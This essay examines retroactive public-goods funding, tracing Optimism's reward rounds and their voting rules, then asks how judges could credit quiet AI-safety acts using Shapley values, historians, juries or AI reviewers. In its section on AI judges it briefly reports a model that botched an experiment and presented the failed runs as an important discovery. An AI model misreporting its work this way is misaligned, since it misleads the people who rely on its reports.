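The voters, called badgeholders and later citizens, had one vote each. They formed the Citizens' House, while holders of OP voted separately in proportion to their tokens. The table combines figures from LamprosDAO's *RetroPGF/RF Evolution & Numbers* with Optimism's records.

| Round | Voters | Money available | What voters did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | $1 million | Voted for projects, with each extra vote for the same project costing more |
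| 2 | 74 | 10 million OP | Proposed a sum for each project; the mean counted |
| 3 | 145 | 30 million OP | Proposed a sum for each project; the median counted |
| 4 | 133 | 10 million OP | Chose how to weigh measures of use |
| 5 | 111 | 8 million OP | Divided money within small groups of projects |
| 6 | 178 | Up to 3.5 million OP | Divided money among contributors to governance |
| Season 7 | About 91 in one of two votes | Up to 16 million OP | Chose between formulas |

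For Round 2, in early 2023, Optimism's *RetroPGF2* lists 14 voters from the first round, 21 selected by the Optimism Foundation and 10 elected by token holders. These 45 people then nominated another 29. The 74 voters had to divide 10 million OP among about 200 projects with few tools, and many made their own spreadsheets. They funded 195 projects.

Round 3, later that year, was much larger. *RetroPGF 3* (Cuesta Cañada, 2024) counts 1,594 applicants, of which reviewers excluded 967 for spam and other rule violations. Voters considered 643 projects and paid 501. Optimism had replaced the mean with the median, the middle vote when all are ranked, because one friendly voter can easily raise a mean. A project also needed votes from at least 17 people to receive anything.

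For all 643 projects to reach the minimum of 17 votes, the average voter would have had to assess about 75. Applicants worried that too few people would look at their work, so they wrote to voters to ask for support. In a small poll, voters reported receiving more than 15 such messages each, and several described the round as a popularity contest. Voters could publish lists of recommended projects to help one another, but nobody checked the quality of the lists.

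The payments also varied less than the projects' usefulness probably did. A project in the top 1 per cent received about 300,000 OP, only around six times the median of 45,000. The 20 per cent of applications that brought Optimism the most fee revenue received only 5 per cent of the rewards. Large teams also received less per person. Protocol Guild, a group of more than 100 people who maintain Ethereum, won the biggest award, 660,000 OP, but that was only about 6,000 per member, while the 112 people who applied as individuals averaged 15,000.

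Blockworks' *Optimism squabbles over public goods funding to VC-backed projects* reports another dispute, over whether projects with venture capital should receive any of the 30 million OP, then worth roughly $53 million. The application form asked about grants and donations but not about venture funding. Critics wanted the money to go to people who had no other backers. The Foundation replied that the programme was never meant to be a charity and that useful work deserved a reward regardless of who had funded it. A funder of AI safety would face the same complaint if it gave a prize to a researcher who already earned $500,000 a year.

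### Measures of use and panels of experts

In 2024 Optimism held smaller rounds, each for one kind of work. Round 4 was only for applications running on Optimism and related networks. Voters decided how much different measures should count, instead of judging each project as they had before. A voter might want 60 per cent of the money divided according to the number of transactions and 40 per cent according to the number of users, and software would then calculate each project's share.

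In *Lessons learned from two years of Retroactive Public Goods Funding*, Carl Cervone (2024) reports that voters found this much easier. Cervone co-founded Open Source Observer, which supplied the data. A few projects received most of the money, but voters generally thought the top projects had earned it. The numbers helped less in judging quality or very new kinds of software. Optimism also tried to pay extra for open-source code, but found the rule too complicated to apply consistently.

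Software like this leaves a public record each time someone uses it, but no such record exists for a decision to delay a dangerous AI model or for the resignation over a faulty test. Even with good records, voters in Round 4 disagreed about what to reward. Cervone analysed the ballots, which sent 10 million OP to 230 projects, and found three distinct blocs of voters.

Round 5 paid for work on Optimism's core software, which is harder to measure by counting users. Voters went back to judging projects, but each considered a single category of 20 to 30. The organisers added 27 outside experts, found through an algorithm that ranks software developers by reputation. The experts and the ordinary voters chose noticeably different projects. About 80 per cent of survey respondents preferred the experts' choices after seeing both sets of results.

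That result supports using experts, though the comparison was not quite fair to the other voters. A participant in the discussion of Cervone's review pointed out that the organisers had discouraged the two groups from talking to each other. The other voters might have chosen better if they had heard the experts' reasons. In Round 6, Optimism tried a different comparison by inviting 76 randomly picked network users to vote alongside 102 citizens.

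### How splitting a project could win more

Voters in Round 5 complained that the best projects had received too little. The round also gave teams a reason to split one large application into several small ones. Cervone explains that voters liked to give 1 or 2 per cent of the money to anything useful, but few would give more than 10 per cent even to an excellent project.

Suppose five voters consider a team that maintains five tools. The table shows the share of the money that each voter would give it.

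| Voter | One application for all five tools | Each of five separate applications |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 0% |
| B | 2% | 1% |
| C | 4% | 2% |
| D | 12% | 2% |
| E | 15% | 2% |
| Median | 4% | 2% |
| Team's total | 4% | 10% |

With one application, the team receives the median vote of 4 per cent. Voters D and E think it deserves a large reward, but the median would be the same if they had each voted for 4 per cent. With five applications, the team receives a median of 2 per cent on each, or 10 per cent in total. If the category has 1 million OP to give away, splitting the application raises the team's award from 40,000 OP to 100,000 OP, before any scaling to fit the budget. The mean would have given the team 7 per cent either way, because the five voters' combined allocation to the team is the same in both cases.

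But a single self-interested voter can shift the mean, which is why Optimism abandoned it. If voter E is a friend of the team and votes for 40 per cent instead of 15, the mean for a single application rises from 7 to 12 per cent, while the median does not change. *Three Fundamental Problems in Ethereum Public Goods Funding* (dwddao, sejalrekhan97 and colleagues) describes this as an unsolved conflict, since voting rules that resist self-interested voters also tend to hide how much better the best work is.

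Cervone estimated that a large project would win 3 to 5 per cent on its own and 5 to 10 per cent if split into five parts. He gave these figures from memory and did not count how many teams had split their work. A ban on splitting would be hard to write, because a team that maintains five tools can honestly list them separately. The Round 3 payments to individuals show a similar advantage for applying in small units.

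*A Social Choice Analysis of Optimism's Retroactive Project Funding* (2026) proposes a rule under which voters can't gain by misstating their preferences. Such a rule would make the ballots more trustworthy, but it would not by itself stop a team from splitting its work into several entries.

### Voting on a formula

In early 2025 Optimism combined measures of use with human judgment. For applications, Cervone's *Retro Funding S7* (2025) offered voters three formulas. All three used the money deposited in an application, its transactions, the fees its users paid and its number of active users, but they differed in how much they rewarded current use, growth, and use that lasted from one period to the next.

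Suppose an application goes from 100 transactions one month to 150 the next. It scores 150 for current use, 50 for growth and 100 for lasting use. If it goes from 150 to 100, it scores zero for growth and 100 on the other two. A formula that weights growth heavily therefore scores the two cases very differently, while one based on lasting use scores them the same.

Voters could approve more than one formula. The balanced one, called Goldilocks, received 53 approvals, the one that favoured large projects received 36, and the one that favoured fast growth received 16. The choice may have made little difference to the biggest applications, because Aave and Aerodrome, two financial services, were among the top five under every formula in a simulation before the vote. The leading recipients that season were Uniswap, Aerodrome and Velodrome, all token exchanges. A second programme rewarded tools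 for software developers.

By then Optimism had moved far from asking people to recognise good deeds. The formula was quick and predictable, and nobody had to lobby for votes, but it could pay only for what Optimism had decided to count.

### Did the rewards bring forth better work?

In late 2024, after reviewing Rounds 2 to 5, Cervone wrote that no data yet showed that retroactive funding produced better outcomes than other methods. His organisation was helping to run the programme and was among the leading recipients of Round 6, so he had good reason to report a success. He wanted faster rounds on fewer subjects, with the results properly measured each time.

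Much of the money went to projects that the rewards can't have prompted anyone to start. Go-ethereum, the most widely used software for running Ethereum, and Solidity, the main language for writing Ethereum applications, both existed years before Optimism and won money in several rounds. The payments may have helped keep these projects going. Round 3 set no limit on how old the work could be, and its 30 largest awards went almost entirely to projects that served Ethereum in general.

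New projects would have had trouble aiming for the rewards, because Optimism changed both the subject and the voting rules so often. Inventors competing for the Royal Agricultural Society's prizes knew years in advance when their type of machine would be eligible. Someone who started writing software for Optimism in 2023 could not have known whether the next round's rewards would depend on popularity, transactions or expert opinion. However, one participant in the discussion of Cervone's review thought that builders were beginning to treat the published measures as a guide to what Optimism would pay for, which is what the programme's designers had hoped for.

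The clearest changes in behaviour came at the application stage. People campaigned for votes, and hundreds of others submitted spam. Cuesta Cañada suspects that many of the spammers came because Optimism had recently given away tokens to its users.

Optimism's smaller rounds allowed some comparison of rewarded and unrewarded subjects, like the one Brunt and colleagues made for farm machinery, but the comparison is difficult because the organisers changed the eligibility rules, the judges and the sums at the same time. After reviewing more than $150 million of funding across Ethereum, dwddao and colleagues still list working out how large a project's benefits are, and what caused them, among the main open problems.

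### From a pause to a change of purpose

On 8 January 2026, Optimism announced that it would run no retroactive rounds for at least 12 months. Optimism's *Season 9* (2026) explains that the organisation needed to become profitable and that coordinating many outside teams had made it less efficient. Optimism planned to focus on its own software, which it called its main public good, and on selling that software to large companies. It also said the Foundation might propose other uses for all or part of the roughly 775 million OP still in reserve.

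Reallocating the tokens required a vote, but the Foundation could stop the rewards without one by not proposing new rounds. A developer who had done useful work in the autumn of 2025, hoping for a reward in 2026, had nowhere to apply. Optimism had not broken a contract, because it had never promised to pay for any particular piece of work.

On the same day, the Foundation proposed spending half of the network's revenue on buying back OP, which would support the token's price. Coinspeaker (2026) reports that Ryan Wyatt, the head of another blockchain company, welcomed the plan but wanted Optimism to lock up or destroy some of its unspent tokens, including the retroactive reserve. Each reward puts more OP on the market, so the promise to fund public goods came at a cost to OP holders, who could vote on its future.

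The Optimism Foundation's *Guide to Season 9* (2026) made the plan firmer, stating that the Foundation would propose reallocating the reserve by early June. GFX Labs, a firm that votes on behalf of token holders, replied that the Foundation had kept changing the goals of its other grant programmes and then blamed the community for the results. But GFX Labs agreed with pausing the retroactive rewards.

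At the start of June the Foundation suspended the Citizens' House indefinitely, so Optimism lost the body that judged merit as well as the rounds in which it did so. The Optimism Foundation's *Governance Update #12* gives low and falling participation as one reason. Another was that the company customers Optimism now wanted could run the software themselves, so they had less need of a vote to protect them from unwelcome changes. The Foundation also planned to take over management of the treasury. One critic replied that Optimism had gone from the most innovative organisation of its kind to "officially killing" it. Another feared that without the Citizens' House, nothing would balance the power of people with many tokens.

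In August token holders voted on a different reserve, 546.9 million OP that Optimism had set aside for its users. Castro (2026), in *Late Vote Flips Optimism's Airdrop Pot into an Enterprise Fund*, values it at about $49 million. The Foundation wanted to use the tokens for deals with companies and other partners. The proposal was losing by 10.9 million votes to 9.2 million until a development team cast 8.5 million in favour in the last few minutes. It passed with 62 per cent. The Defiant's *Optimism Redirects $49.7 Million Airdrop Reserve After Late Deciding Vote* reports that the team says all of its funding comes from Optimism.

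Voters cast about 29 million tokens in that vote, or 1.3 per cent of those in circulation, to decide the use of about an eighth of the total supply. Castro reports opponents' objections that Optimism had encouraged users to expect these tokens, that the new purpose was vague, and that a fund of 686 million OP already existed for similar deals. A participant in the forum discussion, *Re-designating the User Airdrop Allocation as the Strategic Ecosystem Fund*, added that Optimism had no good way to measure what its grants achieved.

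The Optimism Foundation answered that publishing the terms of each deal would help its competitors. It promised to report the total spending once a year and to judge the fund by the money deposited on its main network and the growth in company customers. That is a reasonable way to run a business, but it gives outsiders less to check than the public ballots of the retroactive rounds did.

### What became of the reserve

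The August vote did not affect the tokens for retroactive rewards. The Optimism Foundation's *Collective Year 4 Budget Update and Year 5 Budget Outlook* (2026) puts total commitments at 81.4 million OP, or 9.5 per cent of the original allocation. It lists the other 777.6 million as preserved for future retroactive rewards, so the reallocation the Foundation had planned to propose by June had not happened. The Foundation expects to release none of these tokens before May 2027, while 200 million OP enter circulation from the fund for partners and other development. It says the pause will give it time to evaluate what the earlier rewards achieved.

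The reserve has also lost most of its value. OP was worth about 12 cents at the end of October 2026, 97 per cent below its peak of $4.84 in March 2024, according to Yam News (蕃新聞, 2026). At 12 cents the remaining tokens are worth about $94 million, compared with $3.8 billion at the peak. They would fetch less than that, because the reserve equals a third of all the OP in circulation and selling it quickly would push the price down.

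A developer might have hoped to match the median award in Round 3, which was 45,000 OP. That amount was worth about $218,000 at OP's peak price and about $5,500 by the end of October 2026. A reserve of the payer's own tokens is a weak assurance because the tokens lose value when the payer does badly. The researcher deciding whether to resign over a faulty test would do better with a promise in dollars, backed by assets whose value doesn't depend on the funder's success.

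### Other networks

Several smaller organisations copied Optimism. *Retroactive Funding* (Owocki, March 2026) called the method the most widely adopted new way to fund public goods, but didn't mention that its largest user had stopped two months earlier. Filecoin, a data storage network, had held three rounds of 200,000, 270,000 and 585,000 of its FIL tokens, supporting nearly 200 projects in all. Owocki records no commitment to a fourth. Celo, another blockchain, paid 250,000 of its own tokens to 89 projects. It ran its funding with free software made for such rounds, which cut preparation from months to weeks.

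In Filecoin's second round, 92 per cent of the money went to people who had applied before. Owocki takes this as a warning that judges tend to reward names they know. The returning applicants may instead have done the best work, and the figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many applicants were new. Either way, it would have given newcomers little encouragement.

Pocket Network used part of its rewards from Optimism to hold its own round for the specialists whose work it relied on, giving out tokens worth $475,000. Optimism's voters would hardly have known who those specialists were. An AI safety funder could do the same by giving a successful research group extra money to reward the people who had helped it.

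## How would anyone judge who helped?

Optimism's voters could at least see how much people used each piece of software. Judges looking back on the AI transition would also have to assess warnings, refusals and delays. If the chance that they recognise the researcher's resignation over the faulty test falls from 50 per cent to 5 per cent, the value today of the foundation's $10 million promise falls from about $405,000 to about $40,000.

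### Help, harm or neither

Some safety research also makes AI more capable. Christiano, who proposed impact certificates, helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model to give answers people prefer. It gave developers a practical way to make language models follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests, but it also made the models much easier to sell. OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT, whose success drew a lot of money into the race to build more powerful systems. People who work on AI safety still argue about whether the method has done more good than harm.

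Suppose an invention lowered the risk of catastrophe by two percentage points by making AI systems easier to control, but raised it by between one and three points by leaving the world less time to prepare. Judges wouldn't know whether to give its inventors a large reward or nothing. They also couldn't charge the inventors for any harm, because a retroactive funder can only give rewards. dwddao and colleagues list this limitation among their unsolved problems.

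Judges would learn very little from a good outcome about whether a piece of research helped, because the world goes through the transition only once. Suppose they start with three equally likely views of the research: it cut the risk of catastrophe from 20 to 10 per cent, left it at 20, or raised it to 30. These views imply a 90, 80 or 70 per cent chance of a safe transition, respectively. If the transition does go safely, then by Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise probabilities given new evidence, the judges should give the three views probabilities of 37.5, 33.3 and 29.2 per cent.

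Judges could get more detailed evidence by looking for cases where the method stopped a dangerous act, or by retraining old models without it to see how they behave. It would be much harder to find out how many years later the race would otherwise have begun.

### Dividing the credit

Suppose stopping the release of the model with the faulty test was worth $90 million, and three people were involved: the researcher, a colleague who also knew about the fault, and a manager who could delay the release. If we divide the credit by counterfactual impact, which is the obvious method, the three shares may not add up to $90 million. The table shows three versions of the story, with amounts in millions of dollars for the researcher, the colleague and the manager, in that order.

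| What it took to stop the release | Counterfactual impact | Sum | Shapley value | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three had to act | 90, 90, 90 | 270 | 30, 30, 30 | 90 |
| Any one of them was enough | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 30, 30, 30 | 90 |
| The manager and either of the others | 0, 0, 90 | 90 | 15, 15, 60 | 90 |

In the first version, the release would have gone ahead if any one of the three had not acted. A payer who rewarded each of them for their full counterfactual impact would owe $270 million for $90 million of good. In the second version, removing any one person changes nothing, so the payer would owe nothing. In the third version, the rewards add up to the value of the good done, but the researcher and the colleague get nothing because each could have replaced the other.

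The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, avoids these results. If the three people join the effort one at a time, each person's marginal contribution is the value that the group gains when they join. Their Shapley value is the average of that contribution over all possible orders of joining.

Three people can arrive in six orders. In the third version, the manager's arrival stops the release in the four orders where at least one of the others is already there. The manager's share is therefore four sixths of $90 million, or $60 million. The researcher makes the difference in only one order, when the manager arrives first and the colleague last, so the researcher's share is one sixth, or $15 million. By the same reasoning, the colleague's share is also $15 million.

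The blog post *Shapley values* (2019) lists the properties that single out this rule. The shares add up to the total, people in the same position get the same share, and anyone who would never have made a difference gets nothing. Nobody can gain by waiting to act last. Newton and Leibniz, who each invented calculus, would share the credit equally, although neither had counterfactual impact if the other would have invented it anyway.

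The choice of rule also affects what people do. In one of the post's examples, twenty people can either work together on a project worth 100 units, which fails if anyone is missing, or each do a separate project worth 10. A payer who rewards counterfactual impact offers each person 100 for the joint project and 10 for a separate one, so they all join in and produce 100 units. With Shapley values, the joint project pays each person only 5, so they work separately and produce 200 units in total.

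But the Shapley value can also mislead. Suppose nineteen of the twenty have already committed to the joint project. The last person would add 100 units by joining them and only 10 by working alone, yet would get more credit under the Shapley value for working alone. The rule is better suited to dividing a reward afterwards than to guiding people's choices.

The Shapley value's greatest weakness as a way to divide rewards is that it needs so much information. Three people can form seven groups, and judges have to estimate what each group would have achieved. Ten people can form 1,023 groups, and thirty can form more than a billion. A computer can shorten the arithmetic by sampling some of the orders in which people could have joined, but only one group actually did the work, and judges would have to guess what the others would have achieved.

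The shares also depend on whom the judges count as a separate contributor. *Shapley values* imagines an Indian state that vaccinates 3 million people, and a charity whose reminders persuade another 500,000 to get vaccinated. If the judges count the state as one body, the charity gets credit for 250,000 vaccinations. If they count it as ten separate agencies, all of them necessary, the charity's credit falls to about 45,000. Oddly, the rule also rewards people for being available. If an organisation has one job and three equally qualified applicants, each applicant gets a twelfth of the credit, including the two it didn't hire.

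Nobody could calculate Shapley values for the whole AI transition. They are more useful for small questions, such as how to split one prize among three people who stopped a release. For larger groups, a funder could reward a team and let the members divide the money, since outsiders know less about who did the work.

### Luck and good judgement

Suppose twenty researchers at twenty companies resign over faulty tests, and each test has a one in twenty chance of letting through a model that would do $1 billion of damage. On average, one of the twenty prevents a disaster. If judges reward ex post value, that person gets the whole reward and the other nineteen get nothing, although all twenty acted on the same evidence and took the same risk. Rewarding ex ante value would give all twenty an equal share.

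Paying for good judgement is fairer, but the judges must then find out what each person knew. Someone who resigned in a panic over a one in ten thousand danger has an incentive to say later that it looked like one in twenty. The judges can't detect one such exaggeration from results, and would need a long time to detect even many of them. If twenty researchers were each right that their model had a one in twenty chance of being dangerous, there would still be a 36 per cent chance that none of the models was dangerous.

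Judges who know how things turned out are also prone to hindsight bias, the tendency to believe afterwards that one saw the outcome coming. *Predicting the Past* (Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that historians guard against it by writing down, before an archive opens, what they expect the documents to show and how confident they are. A tournament could compare many historians' guesses about documents that only the organisers had seen.

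A reward fund could use both ideas. It could give some of its judges a file that ends on the day of the resignation and ask them how dangerous the model looked. It could also choose its judges by testing them on old cases whose outcomes they don't know.

Rewarding people for results makes more sense for research that many others have used, because the results are easier to trace and luck matters less over a long career. For a single decision by a frightened employee, a payer would do better to reward the employee's judgement, if there is a record of it.

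### Acts that leave little trace

In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged correctly that it was a false alarm. Soviet secrecy kept the story from the public until the 1990s. By his own account, his superiors reprimanded him for not filling in the log during the emergency.

When someone prevents an accident, there is usually no investigation with witnesses and a report, as there would be if the accident had happened. The person may not know that they prevented it. An engineer who refuses to remove a safety check may leave only a short message, which the company may delete two years later. If the engineer objects in person and the manager gives in, there may be no message.

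A researcher who decides not to publish a dangerous discovery leaves even less evidence, and describing the discovery to claim credit could spread the danger. If someone else publishes the same idea six months later, judges may conclude that the silence achieved nothing, although six months might have been long enough to prepare a defence.

Historians face the same gaps. Gill and colleagues mention documents destroyed in wars, files censored by governments, and people who never wrote much down. If judges reward only what they can document, they will favour people who publish, speak in public and work at organisations that keep good records. To reward quiet acts as well, a fund would have to search for them by interviewing former employees and asking who else deserved credit.

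### Panels, votes and measurements

Research is usually judged by a panel of experts, but experts often disagree. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon et al., 2026) describes two experiments at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. In 2014 and 2021, two separate committees reviewed the same papers, about a tenth of all submissions. Each time, roughly half of the papers accepted by one committee were rejected by the other, so a good paper's acceptance could depend heavily on which committee reviewed it. This is still better than chance. The conference accepts only about a quarter of papers, so committees choosing at random would have rejected about three quarters of each other's choices.

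Repeating the judgement gives people who helped more chances to be recognised. Under the proposal for ten juries, one a year, a person with a 10 per cent chance of winning each jury's prize has a 65 per cent chance of winning at least once. This assumes that the juries make independent mistakes. If the crucial evidence is missing, all ten will probably overlook the same person.

Experts also like what is familiar. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), more than 5,000 scientists rated ideas that AI models had produced from the scientists' own papers. They were more willing to pursue ideas that resembled their own work, although they found those ideas less novel. AI safety researchers disagree about which approaches are useful at all, so the choice of panel could decide which approaches are rewarded.

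Financial interests can do more damage than taste. dwddao and colleagues cite a finding that research paid for by tobacco companies was 90 times more likely to report no harm. AI safety is a small field in which many of the best-informed people work for AI companies, own shares in them or depend on the same few foundations. Excluding all of them would leave a panel that knew much less.

A large vote dilutes any one person's interests, but Optimism found that most voters can't study hundreds of candidates. Counting downloads or citations takes far less effort, but the researcher who resigned would score zero.

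### Leaving it to historians

The economist Robin Hanson would let historians decide long afterwards, when they can see which ideas proved fruitful. They would study a random sample of perhaps 1 per cent of thinkers and rank them against one another. In *Intellectual Prestige Futures*, on Overcoming Bias, he suggests that people set money aside now to pay for this work. At the 7 per cent real return that American shares have averaged since 1871, one dollar would grow to a million in 204 years.

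In the meantime, a prediction market would forecast the verdicts. Traders would buy and sell an asset whose final value depends on a person's rank, and they would get their money back if the historians didn't pick that person. The price would show what traders expect historians to conclude, and an employer or funder could act on it immediately.

Hanson's historians would rank people by how much influence they should have had if others had chosen more fairly whom to listen to. This would help someone who gave a sound warning that everybody ignored. That person had no counterfactual impact, so they would not win an ordinary prize for results.

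A second version, Overcoming Bias' *Shoulda-Listened Futures*, is for authors who think the world has neglected them. Each pays about $10 towards a possible evaluation of one work. If the money earns 3 per cent a year for a century and historians evaluate one work in a hundred, they will have nearly $20,000 to spend on each work they evaluate. The historians must divide a fixed amount of attention among the works, so that one author can gain only if another loses, to stop them from praising everyone who paid.

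A reader objected that later judges may be no fairer. Later generations admire the winners of historical conflicts, so an American who opposed independence in the 1770s might get a worse hearing today than at the time. The reply was that some biases do fade, so a neglected author still has a better chance with posterity. After the AI transition, the winners might be the companies that built the most powerful systems, and historians who grew up with the benefits of AI could see people who delayed those benefits as obstacles.

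The AI transition may also come too soon for compound interest to matter much. Over ten years at 7 per cent, $10 becomes less than $20. If historians evaluate only one work in a hundred, that pays for about $2,000 of a historian's time per work evaluated, but nearly all of the increase comes from evaluating fewer works, and very little from interest. The market would still be useful as a record. Its price on the day before an event would show what informed people believed then, which judges need to know if they want to reward ex ante merit. However, it could not price a secret refusal, and if it had few traders, its prices would be weak evidence about an obscure researcher.

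Hanson proposes testing his idea by giving several teams of historians the same old works and seeing how far their rankings agree. A funder could run this test on safety research from 2016 to 2020 for the price of a few grants. If the teams disagreed about work that anyone can read, there would be little point in asking them to rank private acts of courage.

### Spot checks by people

Buterin, who helped design Optimism's rewards, has proposed a method called deep funding that needs much less human effort. Anyone can submit an automated model that estimates how much each contributor deserves. Human jurors then compare a small random sample of contributors, for instance by saying which of two software projects did more for Ethereum. The models that best match the jurors' answers get the most weight in dividing the money.

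With 1,000 contributors, a jury would have to make 499,500 comparisons to cover every pair, but it might need only a few hundred to tell the good models from the bad ones. The models' owners don't know which pairs the jurors will see, so they have to get the whole list roughly right.

There is some evidence that a model can learn expert taste in this way. Bao and colleagues trained a fairly small AI model on scientists' preferences between pairs of ideas. It predicted their further choices up to 27 per cent better than leading AI judges and agreed with the scientists more closely than reviewers usually agree with one another.

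Deep funding selects the models that best predict what jurors will say, whether or not the jurors are right. If the jurors have never heard of a refusal, or wrongly admire a paper that did harm, the winning model will copy the mistake and apply it to everyone. Deep funding can extend good human judgement to more cases, so the quality of the jury and its evidence matters even more than on an ordinary panel.

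### AI judges

AI systems could read every paper, message and log from the transition, which no human panel could do. They are already useful critics. In a study by Kim and colleagues, 45 scientists spent 469 hours checking 2,960 criticisms that human and AI reviewers had made of 82 scientific papers. They judged 60 per cent of the criticisms from an AI reviewer based on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to be correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48 per cent of those from each paper's best human reviewer. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms were ones that no human had raised.

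The AI reviewers also lost track of long files, misunderstood the customs of specialist fields and exaggerated small faults. They tended to notice the same things, too. Two AI reviewers' criticisms overlapped by 21 per cent on average, compared with 3 per cent for two humans. Suppose each of seven judges is right 70 per cent of the time. A majority vote is right 87 per cent of the time if their mistakes are independent, but only 70 per cent if they all make the same mistakes. A panel of AI systems may therefore be less reliable than its size suggests.

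AI systems seem to be worse at saying how good something is than at finding its faults. Bao and colleagues asked three models to rate scientific ideas, using the same instructions as human experts. The correlation between the models' ratings and the experts' never exceeded 0.35, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. The models rated almost everything a little above the middle of the rating scale, and encouraging them to use extreme scores hardly changed this. A judge like this would find that nearly everyone had helped somewhat, and would reward a useless project almost as much as an excellent one.

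The models also overrated AI-generated ideas. DeepSeek-R1 gave them an average of 7.3 out of 9 for novelty and gave the scientists' own ideas 6.2. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the averages were 6.7 and 4.4. AI systems do a growing share of safety research, so a judge with this bias could favour the researchers who relied on them most.

Those models are well behind the best of late 2026, but newer ones still fall short of careful human work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six leading models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

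*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a mistake that a leading model made in an earlier round of Epoch's tests. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but allowed them too little text, so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important discovery about the models. A judge that made the same mistake with historical records might treat a missing file as proof that nothing had happened.

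The companies that build AI judges would also have an interest in the verdicts. The researcher who resigned would have good reason to object if a model made by their former employer decided the award. For now, AI systems would be most useful for searching the records and presenting the evidence on both sides, while people from outside the companies decide who gets paid.

### What could a wiser civilisation know?

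Today's AI judges may be a poor guide to the judges who would exist after the transition. Oliver Habryka wouldn't worry much about leaving a clear record, because he expects a superintelligent humanity to be very good at working out what people did and whether it helped. It might, for instance, run detailed simulations of the past. He calls this one of his best guesses and says he is far from certain.

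Much of the evidence may well survive. Messages, meeting recordings and code edit histories already document working life at AI companies in great detail. If the transition comes within ten years, most of the people involved will still be alive to answer questions. A civilisation with unlimited patience could compare these records with people's answers and catch many lies.

But intelligence can't replace every lost document. Hobsbawm, the British historian, thought that much of the existing writing on Soviet history would have to be thrown away after the archives opened, however ingenious its guesses. Gill and colleagues describe a historian who concluded that Britain's First World War debts to the United States had ceased to matter by 1940, when Churchill and Roosevelt became close. Documents later found in archives on both sides of the Atlantic showed that the debts went on causing friction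 for decades.

A superintelligent historian would guess better than these people did, but would still need some evidence. Suppose a manager delays a release, either because a researcher persuaded the manager during a walk or because the manager had already decided to. If both people have died and every surviving record is equally likely in either case, the records can't favour either explanation. Simulations wouldn't help, because simulations with and without the conversation would both fit the surviving records.

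The future payer could still be fair on average. If it thought there was a 30 per cent chance that the researcher had persuaded the manager, it could pay 30 per cent of the reward. Most people would prefer this to a 30 per cent chance of the full amount. But the payer would also pay many people who had done nothing, and those who had done the most in secret would lose the most. Habryka's claim is most convincing for acts that left plenty of evidence that today's judges only lack the time or skill to interpret.

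### Records worth keeping now

A good record would show what someone knew when they acted. Before resigning, the researcher could write a dated note that described the fault in the test, estimated the chance of serious harm, and listed who else knew and what they were likely to do. Judges could use the estimate to assess ex ante merit and the list to assess counterfactual impact. Both would be more believable than an account the researcher wrote after a reward was offered.

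In the discussion of the research agenda by dwddao and colleagues, a commenter who builds public goods on Ethereum proposed a similar form for finished work. It would record the work and how to reproduce it, one important measurement from before and after the work, what would have happened without it, who checked the claims and when, and what earlier work it relied on. Listing the earlier work would help judges find contributors who never applied for a reward.

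Some notes would have to stay private. A person can prove that a note existed on a certain date without revealing it by publishing a cryptographic hash, a short code that a computer calculates from the text. Changing even one letter of the note would produce a different code. However, someone could write one note predicting disaster and another safety, publish both codes, and later reveal only the note that proved right. Depositing notes with a trusted archive that records how many each person has filed would prevent this. The archive would need legal advice, because an employee's note may contain company secrets.

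AI companies are better placed than outsiders to record near misses, refused instructions and delayed releases, since they already hold most of the documents. But they also have reasons to delete anything that might embarrass them in court. A foundation that planned to pay rewards could fund interviews with people who leave these companies and keep the recordings sealed until an agreed date.

The same archive could hold the papers that researchers decide not to publish. Britain's National Archives keeps many government files closed for twenty years, but historians generally know which files are closed. The research archive could likewise publish a dated list of every paper it held, with the authors' names if they agreed, and keep the contents sealed until the danger had passed.

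## How would people game the promise, and could it do harm?

Better records would help judges find people who deserve a reward, but they would not fix the promise's worst flaw, which is that it doesn't penalize harm. The lowest possible reward is zero, and nobody would receive anything if the AI transition ended in catastrophe. Someone whose project might do great good or great harm therefore has a financial incentive to consider only the possible good.

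Suppose a project has an even chance of doing $10 million worth of good or $20 million worth of harm. On average it does $5 million of harm, so nobody should start it. But if a funder pays in full for good results, the project's impact certificate will be worth $10 million half the time and nothing otherwise. Ignoring delay, the certificate is worth $5 million at the start, and investors can expect a profit if the project costs less than that. The price would be the same even if they all agreed that the project is harmful on average.

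Astral Codex Ten gives a similar example. A $1 million malaria project has a 75 per cent chance of doing $5 million worth of good and a 25 per cent chance of giving people cancer, which would do $100 million worth of harm. On average, the project does more than $20 million worth of net harm, yet investors can expect to get back $3.75 million.

### Markets for harmful projects

In *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects* (2022), Owen Cotton-Barratt and the forum writer Ofer argue that this flaw matters most in work on catastrophic risks, because work meant to prevent a catastrophe can often cause one. A virus studied to prepare for the next pandemic could leak from the laboratory. A paper on making AI safer could help someone build a more powerful system. They tentatively thought that launching impact markets would do more harm than good.

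One defence is for funders to pay no more than a project's ex ante value, even if it turned out better. Denis Drescher's team at Impact Markets proposed a rule of this kind, under which the backers of the project with even odds would get nothing even if it succeeded. But hindsight bias could lead the judges to underrate the danger. If they decide the chance of harm was one in four instead of one in two, the ex ante value looks like a gain of $2.5 million, and they will pay.

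One careless funder can also undo the caution of the rest, because investors care about the most that anyone will pay. Suppose each funder has an independent 2 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that a harmful project was a good bet. With five funders, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is about 10 per cent. With a hundred, it is about 87 per cent. Having many independent funders protects investors when one changes its mind, but it also makes harmful projects easier to finance.

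Commenting on the 2022 post, one of its writers uses OpenAI as a hypothetical case. Even if everyone had agreed when OpenAI began that it would probably do harm, investors who saw a 10 per cent chance of a later funder paying $1 billion for its certificates would have valued them at about $100 million. Sceptics who tried to push the price lower would have lost money on average.

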